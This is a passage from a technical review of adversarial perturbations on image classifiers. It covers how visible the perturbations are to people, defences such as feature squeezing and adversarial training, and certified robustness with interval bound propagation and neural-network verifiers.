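| Task | False alarms | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs in succession, same or different | 4.1% | 7% (3%) | 11% (7%) | 39% (36%) | – |
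| Panda with FGSM noise, strength set by the viewer | – | – | About 50% | – | – |
| Two faces side by side, pick the altered one | – | – | 35% (2.5–35%) | 60.8% (41–61%) | 88.3% (82–88%) |
| Single bird photographs, after seeing examples | In a chart only | Low | Over 50% | Over 80% | – |
| Single images with M-Attack-V2 | 6.9% at 8 levels, 2% at 16 | – | – | 27.4% (22%) | 42% (41%) |

### Why the results differ

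Part of the disagreement comes from how willing people were to say they saw something. The viewers in the M-Attack-V2 test were cautious, with only 2% false alarms at 16 levels, so they probably didn't report many images that looked slightly wrong. The simple correction doesn't allow for this, because it assumes people either see a change or see nothing.

Signal detection theory provides another correction. It assumes that each image gives the viewer a noisy impression of how altered it looks, and that the viewer answers "altered" when the impression passes a personal threshold. The detection and false alarm rates together show how far apart the impressions of altered and unaltered images are, wherever the threshold lies. If the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, these rates can be converted to the score of a viewer who favors neither answer,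 for whom chance is 50%. In the M-Attack-V2 test, this viewer would be right 67% of the time at 8 levels and 82% at 16. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, the scores would be 55%, 60% and 77% at 2, 4 and 8 levels.

By this calculation, a perturbation of 16 levels was easy to see in both tests that used it, even though one group flagged 42% of the images and the other flagged 88%. The gap at 8 levels also narrows. The comparison is only rough because the calculation treats all viewers as one person.

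The tasks also differed in how easily people could compare an altered image with its original. Sen and colleagues' viewers could switch back and forth freely, while Laidlaw's saw each image for one second, with a blank screen in between. This may explain why half of the first group noticed FGSM noise at about 4 levels, while only 7% of the second group noticed changes of that size. But access to the original can't explain all the differences in detection, because the highest rate at 8 levels came from people who judged single bird photographs. Those viewers had seen examples beforehand and saw each bird several times.

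All of these viewers knew they were looking for changes. Someone scrolling through pictures without suspecting anything would probably notice fewer, but none of these experiments measured the difference.

The images also differed. Bird photographs often have sky or blurred leaves in the background, which hide less grain than a busy street scene would. The faces were high-resolution photographs, so noise in single pixels may have looked finer than in a 224-by-224 image. None of the online tests controlled the screen or the viewing distance. We can't separate these effects by comparing the published percentages, because each group used different pictures, tasks and attacks.

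### The same budget with four attacks

Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the attack method in a second test. Ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

The table also gives the average size of each attack's perturbations, as measured in the paper's main experiments.

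| Attack | Share of its images picked | Mean absolute change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 levels | 14.5 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 levels | 15.3 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 levels | 11.2 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 levels | 9.2 levels |

The percentages rank the attacks by visibility, but they aren't detection rates. Everyone had to pick half the images, so the four shares had to average 50%, however visible the perturbations were. Even if all 40 images had been covered in obvious noise, people would have left 20 of them unpicked. The ranking does show that methods with the same L-infinity budget can differ a great deal in visibility.

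The total size of the change explains part of the ranking, since the two attacks whose images people picked most often, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, also made the largest average changes. But people picked AnyAttack's images much more often than SSA-CWA's, even though SSA-CWA changed the images slightly more, so the pattern of the noise must matter too.

### Ballots and AI-generated pictures

Some attacks only need to escape a casual glance. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who takes over a ballot printer and adds noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name, so that a machine learning model reading the ballot may count the bubble as filled. Mahmood and colleagues showed in 2025 that printed and scanned L-infinity attacks can fool such models. Kamal and colleagues compared six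 kinds of attack and printed and scanned 144,000 examples.

Their standard for visibility is that a voter who looks at the ballot shouldn't think someone has filled it in or tampered with it. An attack could still meet part of that standard if the voter saw a faint grey texture but took it for poor printing. In other ways, the attacker's task is harder than with a photograph. A blank bubble is mostly plain paper, with no texture to hide the noise, and the voter can compare it with the other candidate's clean bubble on the same page.

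The budget also applies to the image file sent to the printer, whereas the voter sees ink on paper. L2 and L-infinity attacks were the most effective on digital images, but after printing and scanning, L1 or L2 attacks were the most effective, depending on the model. A perturbation that people accept on a screen may therefore look different on a ballot and may fool the machine less often. The bubbles are greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels, so results for ballots are weak evidence about colour photographs with the same budget.

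Pictures on social media raise a similar issue. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released *RAID*, a set of 216,000 attacked images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. The images are 256 by 256 pixels, with budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues describe such perturbations as often imperceptible, but the viewing tests don't support that description for the two larger budgets, since people picked out most of the altered faces at 16 levels. However, the attacker only needs the picture to look believable, and someone who has never seen the original could mistake the noise for heavy compression.

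### Which budgets are imperceptible

Perturbations of 1 or 2 levels can reasonably be called imperceptible in normal viewing of ordinary photographs about 224 to 299 pixels on each side. Redgrave and Czajka report that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that only about 3% of viewers saw changes at 2 levels. A careful viewer who can switch between the original and perturbed images may still find a difference.

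A budget of 4 levels is better described as hard to notice. Few people saw the change in a quick comparison, but a majority flagged it in the bird photographs, and half noticed it on the panda when they could adjust the perturbation themselves. At 8 levels, between a fifth and four-fifths of viewers spotted the attack, depending on the test, so "imperceptible" is wrong as a general description. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their 8-level attack on confidence scores as "small", which is more accurate. At 16 levels or more, people who are looking for a perturbation can usually tell altered images from clean ones, although they may still miss it with some attacks or in some pictures.

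These limits don't apply to the small images on which researchers most often use a budget of 8/255. None of the detection tests used CIFAR-10 images, and enlarging them for viewing makes the noise easier to see.

An attacker with full access to an undefended network can fool it with changes well below the size that people notice. In Redgrave and Czajka's experiments, two ordinary networks correctly identified the species in 74% and 77% of the bird photographs. AutoAttack lowered both figures to less than 0.2% with changes of at most one level.

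Attackers without access to a model's internals often need larger perturbations. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, a commercial vision-language model, on 13% of images at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. Against Grok 4.7, another commercial model, it succeeded on 57% at 4/255 and 98% at 8/255.

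## Training models to resist attacks within the limit

Some defences clean the image before it reaches the network, and others change how the network learns.

### Rounding colours to fewer levels

Image files store far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu and colleagues proposed removing some of this detail, either by smoothing differences between pixels or by rounding colour values to fewer levels. Rounding turns many slightly different images into the same image, which erases some small perturbations.

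Rounding every pixel value to pure black or pure white, like rounding to whole levels, suits a per-pixel limit. An attacker has to move a black pixel by at least half of the full range to make it round to white. A per-pixel limit of 0.3 prevents that, but an L1 or L2 limit may not.

MNIST digits are an easy case because nearly all their pixels are ink or blank paper, and rounding those pixels to 0 or 1 undoes any change of up to 0.3. The attacker can flip only the grey pixels along the edges of strokes, which have values between 0.2 and 0.8.

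Photographs use the whole range of colour values. If a program rounds each colour channel to eight settings, neighbouring settings are about 36 levels apart. With evenly spread colour values, 44% of them would lie within 8 levels of a rounding boundary, so an attacker could push them across it. Rounding would then turn a change of at most 8 levels into one of about 36. With only two settings, an attacker could push about 6% of the values across the boundary, but the photograph would lose most of its detail.

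Xu and colleagues also used squeezing to detect attacks. Their detector runs the network on the original image and on squeezed copies, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. Against eleven attacks, it detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But these attacks were not designed to evade the defence, and the researchers said they could not guarantee that an attacker who knew about it would fail.

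Stronger attacks soon got past feature squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, designed attacks that took the squeezing into account. Rounding works best against attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), Sharma and Chen got past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by setting existing attacks to produce more confident errors. The detector compares the network's predictions before and after squeezing, so it misses an attack when the network confidently gives the same wrong answer both times.

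### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training leaves the image alone and changes the network's parameters, written θ. It tries to solve a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximization searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image, and the outer minimization trains the network as usual on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner part. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust.

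A recent version for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the network on a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 unaltered images and records its predictions.
2. It adds a random perturbation within the limit to each image.
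3. It takes ten PGD steps of 2 levels each, which push the network's predictions away from the recorded ones. After every step, it clips the changes to 8 levels.
4. It runs the network on the unaltered and attacked images and computes a loss with two parts. One part penalises wrong answers on the unaltered images. The other, with five times the weight, penalises differences between the two sets of predictions.
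5. It uses back-propagation to adjust the parameters so that this loss falls.

Ten steps of 2 levels can move a value by 20 levels, enough to cross its whole range from −8 to +8. In the two-part loss, called TRADES, a larger weight on the second part favours robustness over accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy).

Bartoldson and colleagues measured training compute in forward passes. An ordinary training step takes about three: one to compute the output and the equivalent of two for back-propagation. In adversarial training, each PGD step takes two, so the ten steps of the attack take 20. Recording the clean predictions adds one, and computing the final loss and its gradient adds six. The total is 27, or nine times the compute of ordinary training.

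Training can also fail if the limit is too large. Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at several limits. Its accuracy under attack was 95.5% at a limit of 0.1 and 91.1% at 0.3, but at 0.4 it fell to 11.35% on both attacked and unaltered digits. Since 11.35% of the MNIST test digits are 1s, the network had probably learned to classify every image as a 1. Rounding to black and white would still undo a change of 0.4 to a pure black or white pixel, so a classifier that resists such changes may well exist, and the collapse looks like a failure of the training method.

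### What the training buys

Adversarial training already makes a large difference at a limit of one level. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) used Auto-PGD to test two small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training at 8 levels.

| Limit during the test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
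| 1 level | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2 levels | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4 levels | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8 levels | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12 levels | – | 28.1% |
| 16 levels | – | 12.0% |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy is about 10 percentage points lower on unaltered images, but 32 points higher when the attacker can change each value by one level. Its accuracy falls gradually as the limit increases, with no sudden drop beyond the 8 levels used in training.

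Larger networks and more training images have raised these figures substantially. The next table shows some of the improvements, from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for a limit of 8/255.

| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Method of Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
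| Extra photographs and a larger network | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, correctly classifies nearly 30 percentage points more attacked images than the 2018 method. Its clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the ordinary network on the same list. However, the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without the synthetic images, so the comparison understates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

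Some other published defences failed completely. Four networks on the list have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies below 2%.

### A record that fell under a better attack

Amini and colleagues appeared to raise the record to 75.28% without retraining the network. Their method, MeanSparse, adds an operation before each of the network's activation functions, the components that make it non-linear. The network groups its internal signals into channels, and MeanSparse computes the average and standard deviation of each channel over the training images. If a signal is close enough to its channel's average, the operation replaces it with that average. Otherwise, it leaves the signal unchanged.

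If a channel averages 2.0 and the operation flattens everything within 0.1 of that average, signals of 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2.0, while 2.3 stays the same. Amini and colleagues argued that small variations near the average carry little information about ordinary images but that attackers can exploit them. Adding MeanSparse to the 73.71% network hardly changed its clean accuracy.

The operation also causes gradient masking, because a small change to a signal inside the flattened range has no effect on the output.

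Amini and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further tests on a smaller network. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, MeanSparse raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%. Under an attack designed to avoid the flattened signals, accuracy was 53.6% with MeanSparse and 51.6% without it. But Square Attack was weak on this network, since Auto-PGD had cut accuracy without MeanSparse to 49.1%, and the other attack still computed its gradients through the flat operation.

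A better attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real network to get the output, but replaces the flat operation with a smoother substitute when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is inexact but gives the attack a direction to follow. With this change, Auto-PGD reduced the network's robust accuracy from the 75.28% listed on RobustBench to 73.10%, below the 73.71% it had without MeanSparse. MeanSparse had also raised another network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the better attack reduced it to 68.94%. The apparent gains had therefore come from blocked gradients, even though AutoAttack includes a part that doesn't use gradients.

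### ImageNet and the loss of clean accuracy

For ImageNet at 4/255, Amini and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 59.56% and a clean accuracy of 78.92% for the leading network at the time. They reported 62.12% robust accuracy after adding MeanSparse, but measured it with standard AutoAttack. A similar gain disappeared on CIFAR-10, so 59.56% is the safer number to use.

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy without comparing it to what ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The table gives their average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, to the best ordinary model and to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

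| Images and limit | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing an adversarially trained model with an ordinary model of similar design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy than comparing it with the best ordinary model, which often has a different architecture. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related design rather than an identical one, but the L-infinity gap for exact matches was about the same, at 7.9 points. Matched models could still differ in their training data and methods.

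These averages include old and weak defences. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity group were 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, and those for ImageNet were 13.1 points below. The loss of accuracy has shrunk, but someone choosing a model for ImageNet photographs still gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy for protection against changes of 4 levels.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

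A network trained under one norm gains some protection under others. Amini and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and it had a robust accuracy of 60.0% under an L2 limit of about 0.5. That is much better than no protection, but the best network trained for that L2 limit, which was also much larger, reached 85.0%.

Protection against L1 attacks is weaker. Sharma and Chen tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, using an attack that penalises both the L1 norm and the square of the L2 norm. They made adversarial digits using three undefended networks, then tried them on the defended one. At the attack's best settings, the defended network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 98.5% of the time and any wrong answer 99.8%.

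These attacks changed some pixels by almost the full range, from black to white or white to black, so they don't contradict a claim about changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. One version fooled the network on 99.6% of digits with a smaller total change than that limit allows, concentrated in fewer pixels. Its changes had an average L1 norm of 57.7, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 would give 235. Their average L2 norm was 5.8, compared with a maximum of 8.4 under the limit.

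*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with several kinds of attack. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower under the most damaging kind than under L-infinity attacks. The abstract calls this the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the paper's results. The paper also attaches the wrong names to some RobustBench scores, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Croce and Hein provide clearer evidence. Their L-infinity-trained network lost most of its robust accuracy under L1 attacks.

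Defenders can train a model to resist attacks under several norms at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes training on either the most damaging of several attacks for each image or the average loss from all of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines the norms in a single attack, which computes a step for each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

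Training a network for several norms usually makes it somewhat less robust under each one than training for that norm alone, because it has to give the right answer over a larger region. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. For real photographs, experiments can measure the trade-off with current methods, but they can't show whether a better method could avoid it.

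### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem at 8/255. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven versions of the image generators to vary image quality, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares statistics of synthetic and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

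They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the network's size and its training data. For perfect synthetic images, with a FID of 0, one of the formulas is:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The last term stays at 0.48 however large N and D become.

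The formula predicts the TRADES loss, so the researchers used their test results to convert it to accuracy under a PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 gives the predicted plateau of 89.8%. With the best image generator in the study, the remaining loss is about 0.56, and the plateau falls to about 84%.

The laws were useful for planning at scales near those tested. They correctly predicted that the previous record holder was too large for its computing budget. A network less than a third its size, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% on the same budget, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The laws also suggest that the network and its dataset should grow at roughly the same rate when the synthetic images are good. The group's best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, including repeats of some of the 300 million synthetic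 images.

The distant predictions are much less certain. Another formula in the same study predicts a loss of 0.52 even with perfect images, which the same conversion translates to an accuracy plateau of about 87%. Both estimates assume that trends measured below 75% accuracy continue far beyond it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10 to the power 30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the powerful chips available in 2024. A more efficient training method than those they studied could change that estimate.

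### Images whose label changes inside the limit

The plateau could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as high or low. They then did the same for the original images. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

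On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they would also have labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The claim that people fail on about 10% of attacked images comes from this estimate.

The researchers used a different rule to decide which images had become invalid, meaning they no longer fitted their labels. An image stayed valid if at least two of the four judges, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the full test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The other invalid images were mostly unclear.

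Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%, so a gap of about 17 percentage points remains.

Three people are enough to show that the problem exists. Sharif and colleagues had already changed how people labelled photographs, using an L-infinity limit of about 25 levels. The newer study found examples at a limit of 8 levels, and the weaker attack used in training can also produce them.

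The study can't establish that the true share is 10%. All three judges belonged to the team that proposed the explanation, and other people might disagree with them about which animals are recognisable. The judges also made mistakes on the original images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, which accounts for only about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points of error. Some of the rest probably came from pictures that were already hard to recognise.

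Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The people never classified the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and they might have misclassified some of them. AutoAttack also optimized the perturbations to fool a particular network, and an attack designed to confuse people might find label-changing perturbations for many more images within the same limit.

The close match between the 90.46% human estimate and the predicted plateau of 89.8% is therefore weak evidence that invalid images cause the plateau. The ceiling would be 92.7% under the invalid-image rule and about 87% under the alternative scaling law. A larger study with independent viewers could test the explanation properly. Even so, a perfect score on this benchmark is the wrong goal if some of its attacked images no longer match their labels.

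### How robust models categorise other images

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its classification of a training image when the image changes slightly. It doesn't specify where the boundary between two categories should lie farther from those images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet networks trained at an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

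The researchers used an image generator to create pictures on which two of the networks disagreed. A search program adjusted the generator's inputs until one network confidently labelled the picture "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people which of the two categories fitted, with ten people judging each image.

Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other viewers in at least 85% of cases, so the images were not simply too confusing to judge.

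The near-50% result is less striking than it looks because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Whenever one agreed with a person, the other disagreed, so their average agreement had to be 50%. One network could still have matched people about 85% of the time while the others did so much less often, but none of the four was clearly better than the rest.

For a fairer comparison, seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to human judgement. The images were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs.

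Reznik and colleagues' results show that a high score under the L-infinity limit is poor evidence that a network will categorise unfamiliar images as people do. They don't show that the networks failed at the task they were trained for, because the study did not keep its images within 4 levels of a natural photograph. The study also did not include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved the categories closer to human ones or farther from them.

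## Proving that no attack within the limit succeeds

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, as happened with MeanSparse. To rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, a defender needs a proof that covers every image within the limit.

### What a certificate covers

Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It applies to one network, one image and one limit. For an image x with label y, it establishes that:

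for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the network gives y a higher score than any other class.

A certificate implies nothing about other images, larger limits or other kinds of change, such as rotation.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the task as finding the smallest lead that the correct class has over any other class under perturbations within the limit. If that lead is positive, the network is robust on that image. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Most verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, instead compute a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound proves that the network is robust on that image, but the network may still be robust there if the bound is negative.

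Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under the best known attack.

### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest verifier uses interval bound propagation (IBP). A per-pixel limit of ε keeps each colour value between x − ε and x + ε, where x is its original value. The verifier uses these intervals to calculate an interval for every number the network computes.

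A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The program finds the lowest possible total by taking the low end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. The opposite choices give the highest total. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 into one from 0 to 0.3. The proof succeeds if the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class.

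The table works through a made-up network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. The image is a cat.

| Quantity | Formula | Original image | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | x₁ | 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Second input | x₂ | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| First unit before its ReLU | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
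| First unit after its ReLU | h₁ = max(0, z₁) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Second unit before its ReLU | z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Second unit after its ReLU | h₂ = max(0, z₂) | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| "Cat" score | h₁ + h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| "Truck" score | h₁ − h₂ + 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.3 |

At a limit of 0.05, "cat" scores at least 0.3 and "truck" at most 0.1, which proves that no attack within the limit can make "truck" outscore "cat". At a limit of 0.1, "cat" could score as little as 0.2 and "truck" as much as 0.3, so the proof fails.

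Yet no attack within 0.1 can succeed. The lowest "cat" score is computed with h₁ = 0 and the highest "truck" score with h₁ = 0.3, but no single image gives both values. If the program subtracts one score from the other before inserting the intervals, h₁ cancels and the lead of "cat" is 2h₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.2. This calculation proves that the label stays "cat" for every limit below 0.15, where an attack first becomes possible.

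### Why the intervals grow too wide

Subtracting the scores before bounding them corrects only the last layer's calculation. The intervals in every earlier layer are still computed as if related numbers could vary independently.

Suppose one layer computes the sum and difference of two values, and the next layer computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. The second layer outputs the original two values, but their intervals are twice as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, an uncertainty of one level in either direction has grown to 1,024 levels in either direction, about four times the full range of a colour value.

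Linear bounds avoid much of this growth. The verifier bounds each unit's value from below and above with two linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. Shared terms can then cancel, so the bounds stay exact in the example of sums and differences.

ReLUs complicate this because their graph bends at zero. *TorchLean* (2026) sets out three cases. If the interval before the ReLU has no positive values, the output is zero. If it has no negative values, the output equals the input. If it includes both, the verifier needs a sloping line above the ReLU's graph and another below it. For the first hidden unit at a limit of 0.1, the upper line runs from 0 at z₁ = −0.1 to 0.3 at z₁ = 0.3. For the original image, where z₁ = 0.1, the line gives an upper bound of 0.15, half the 0.3 that IBP uses across the whole interval.

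Verifiers can also split an uncertain ReLU into two cases, one for negative inputs and one for positive, and prove each separately. This method, called branch and bound, can settle any case given enough time, but 30 uncertain ReLUs can produce over a billion combinations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in that year's edition of the yearly contest for verifiers combined branch and bound with linear bounds. One set of 60 problems deliberately included 18 that the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds each.

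A certificate is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. The judges recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary between two classes can depend on the rounding.

### Training networks that verifiers can handle

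Even the best verifiers prove very little about networks trained only on attacked images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested one such network, which withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 2/255. The verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

Certified training makes proofs easier by computing the loss from the lowest lead that the intervals allow. This loss is at least as high as the loss under the worst attack, whereas the loss from PGD may be lower. Reducing the interval-based loss pushes the network towards parameters that keep the intervals narrow. Training usually starts with a limit of zero and raises it gradually, since the intervals of a new network can be very wide.

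One might expect tighter bounds to train better networks, but plain intervals have worked best. De Palma attributes this to the loss they produce, which changes more smoothly as the parameters change. Training on intervals alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, however, so recent methods mix the two losses. A method called MTL-IBP uses:

loss = α · (loss from intervals) + (1 − α) · (loss under PGD)

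A larger α makes the network easier to verify, and a smaller one usually improves clean accuracy.

In June 2026, Melis and colleagues replaced the second part with distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher on attacked images. The student then learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. The interval part stays the same. At 8/255, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of images, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images tested.

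### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table compares four recent results with SortNet, a specialised network from 2022. Every method trains a separate network for each limit.

| Method | Reported by | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 2025 benchmark | Melis and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
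| CC-Dist, 2026, average of six runs | De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, 2022 | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

CC-Dist, De Palma's distillation method, matches the teacher's internal signals instead of its final probabilities. Melis and colleagues ran their own comparison at 2/255, in which AD-CERT scored 5.4 percentage points higher than CC-Dist. But CC-Dist reached only 59.80% in their setup, well below De Palma's figure, and the two methods' published results are less than one point apart.

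Progress at 8/255 has been slow. RobustBench lists a network from a 2020 paper with a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so AD-CERT has added 3.6 points in six years. SortNet does better at this limit because its design prevents any class score from changing by more than the largest change to a colour value. If the correct class leads every other class by more than twice the limit, no perturbation within the limit can change the label.

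Failed proofs explain little of the gap between AD-CERT's certified accuracy and 73.71%, the best result without a proof. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered AD-CERT's accuracy to 36.69%, less than one point above its certified accuracy. The networks that verifiers can handle are themselves less accurate, even on unaltered images. They also have only seven layers and are trained without synthetic images, so the comparison overstates how much requiring a proof lowers accuracy.

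The published figures are probably somewhat too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that researchers commonly choose training settings based on results on the test images. Choosing them on separate images instead almost always gave worse results. The paper also found that carefully tuned IBP, a much older method, reached 35.35% at 8/255, nearly the same as its successors.

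### Differences between training seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting parameters. All had a clean accuracy of about 99.4%. At a limit of 0.007, or 1.8 levels, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

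The choice of limit partly explains this spread. The average fell from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a seed that shifts the largest provable limit by a quarter of a level can change the result by about 30 points.

Le and Cao found that this spread was larger than the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, and concluded that such gains are likely unconvincing. However, their networks had ordinary training. For networks with certified training, Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 points across three seeds. A spread that size still casts doubt on AD-CERT's lead of 0.4 points over MTL-IBP at 8/255, but not on the differences of several points between older and newer methods at 2/255.

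### Certificates for total change

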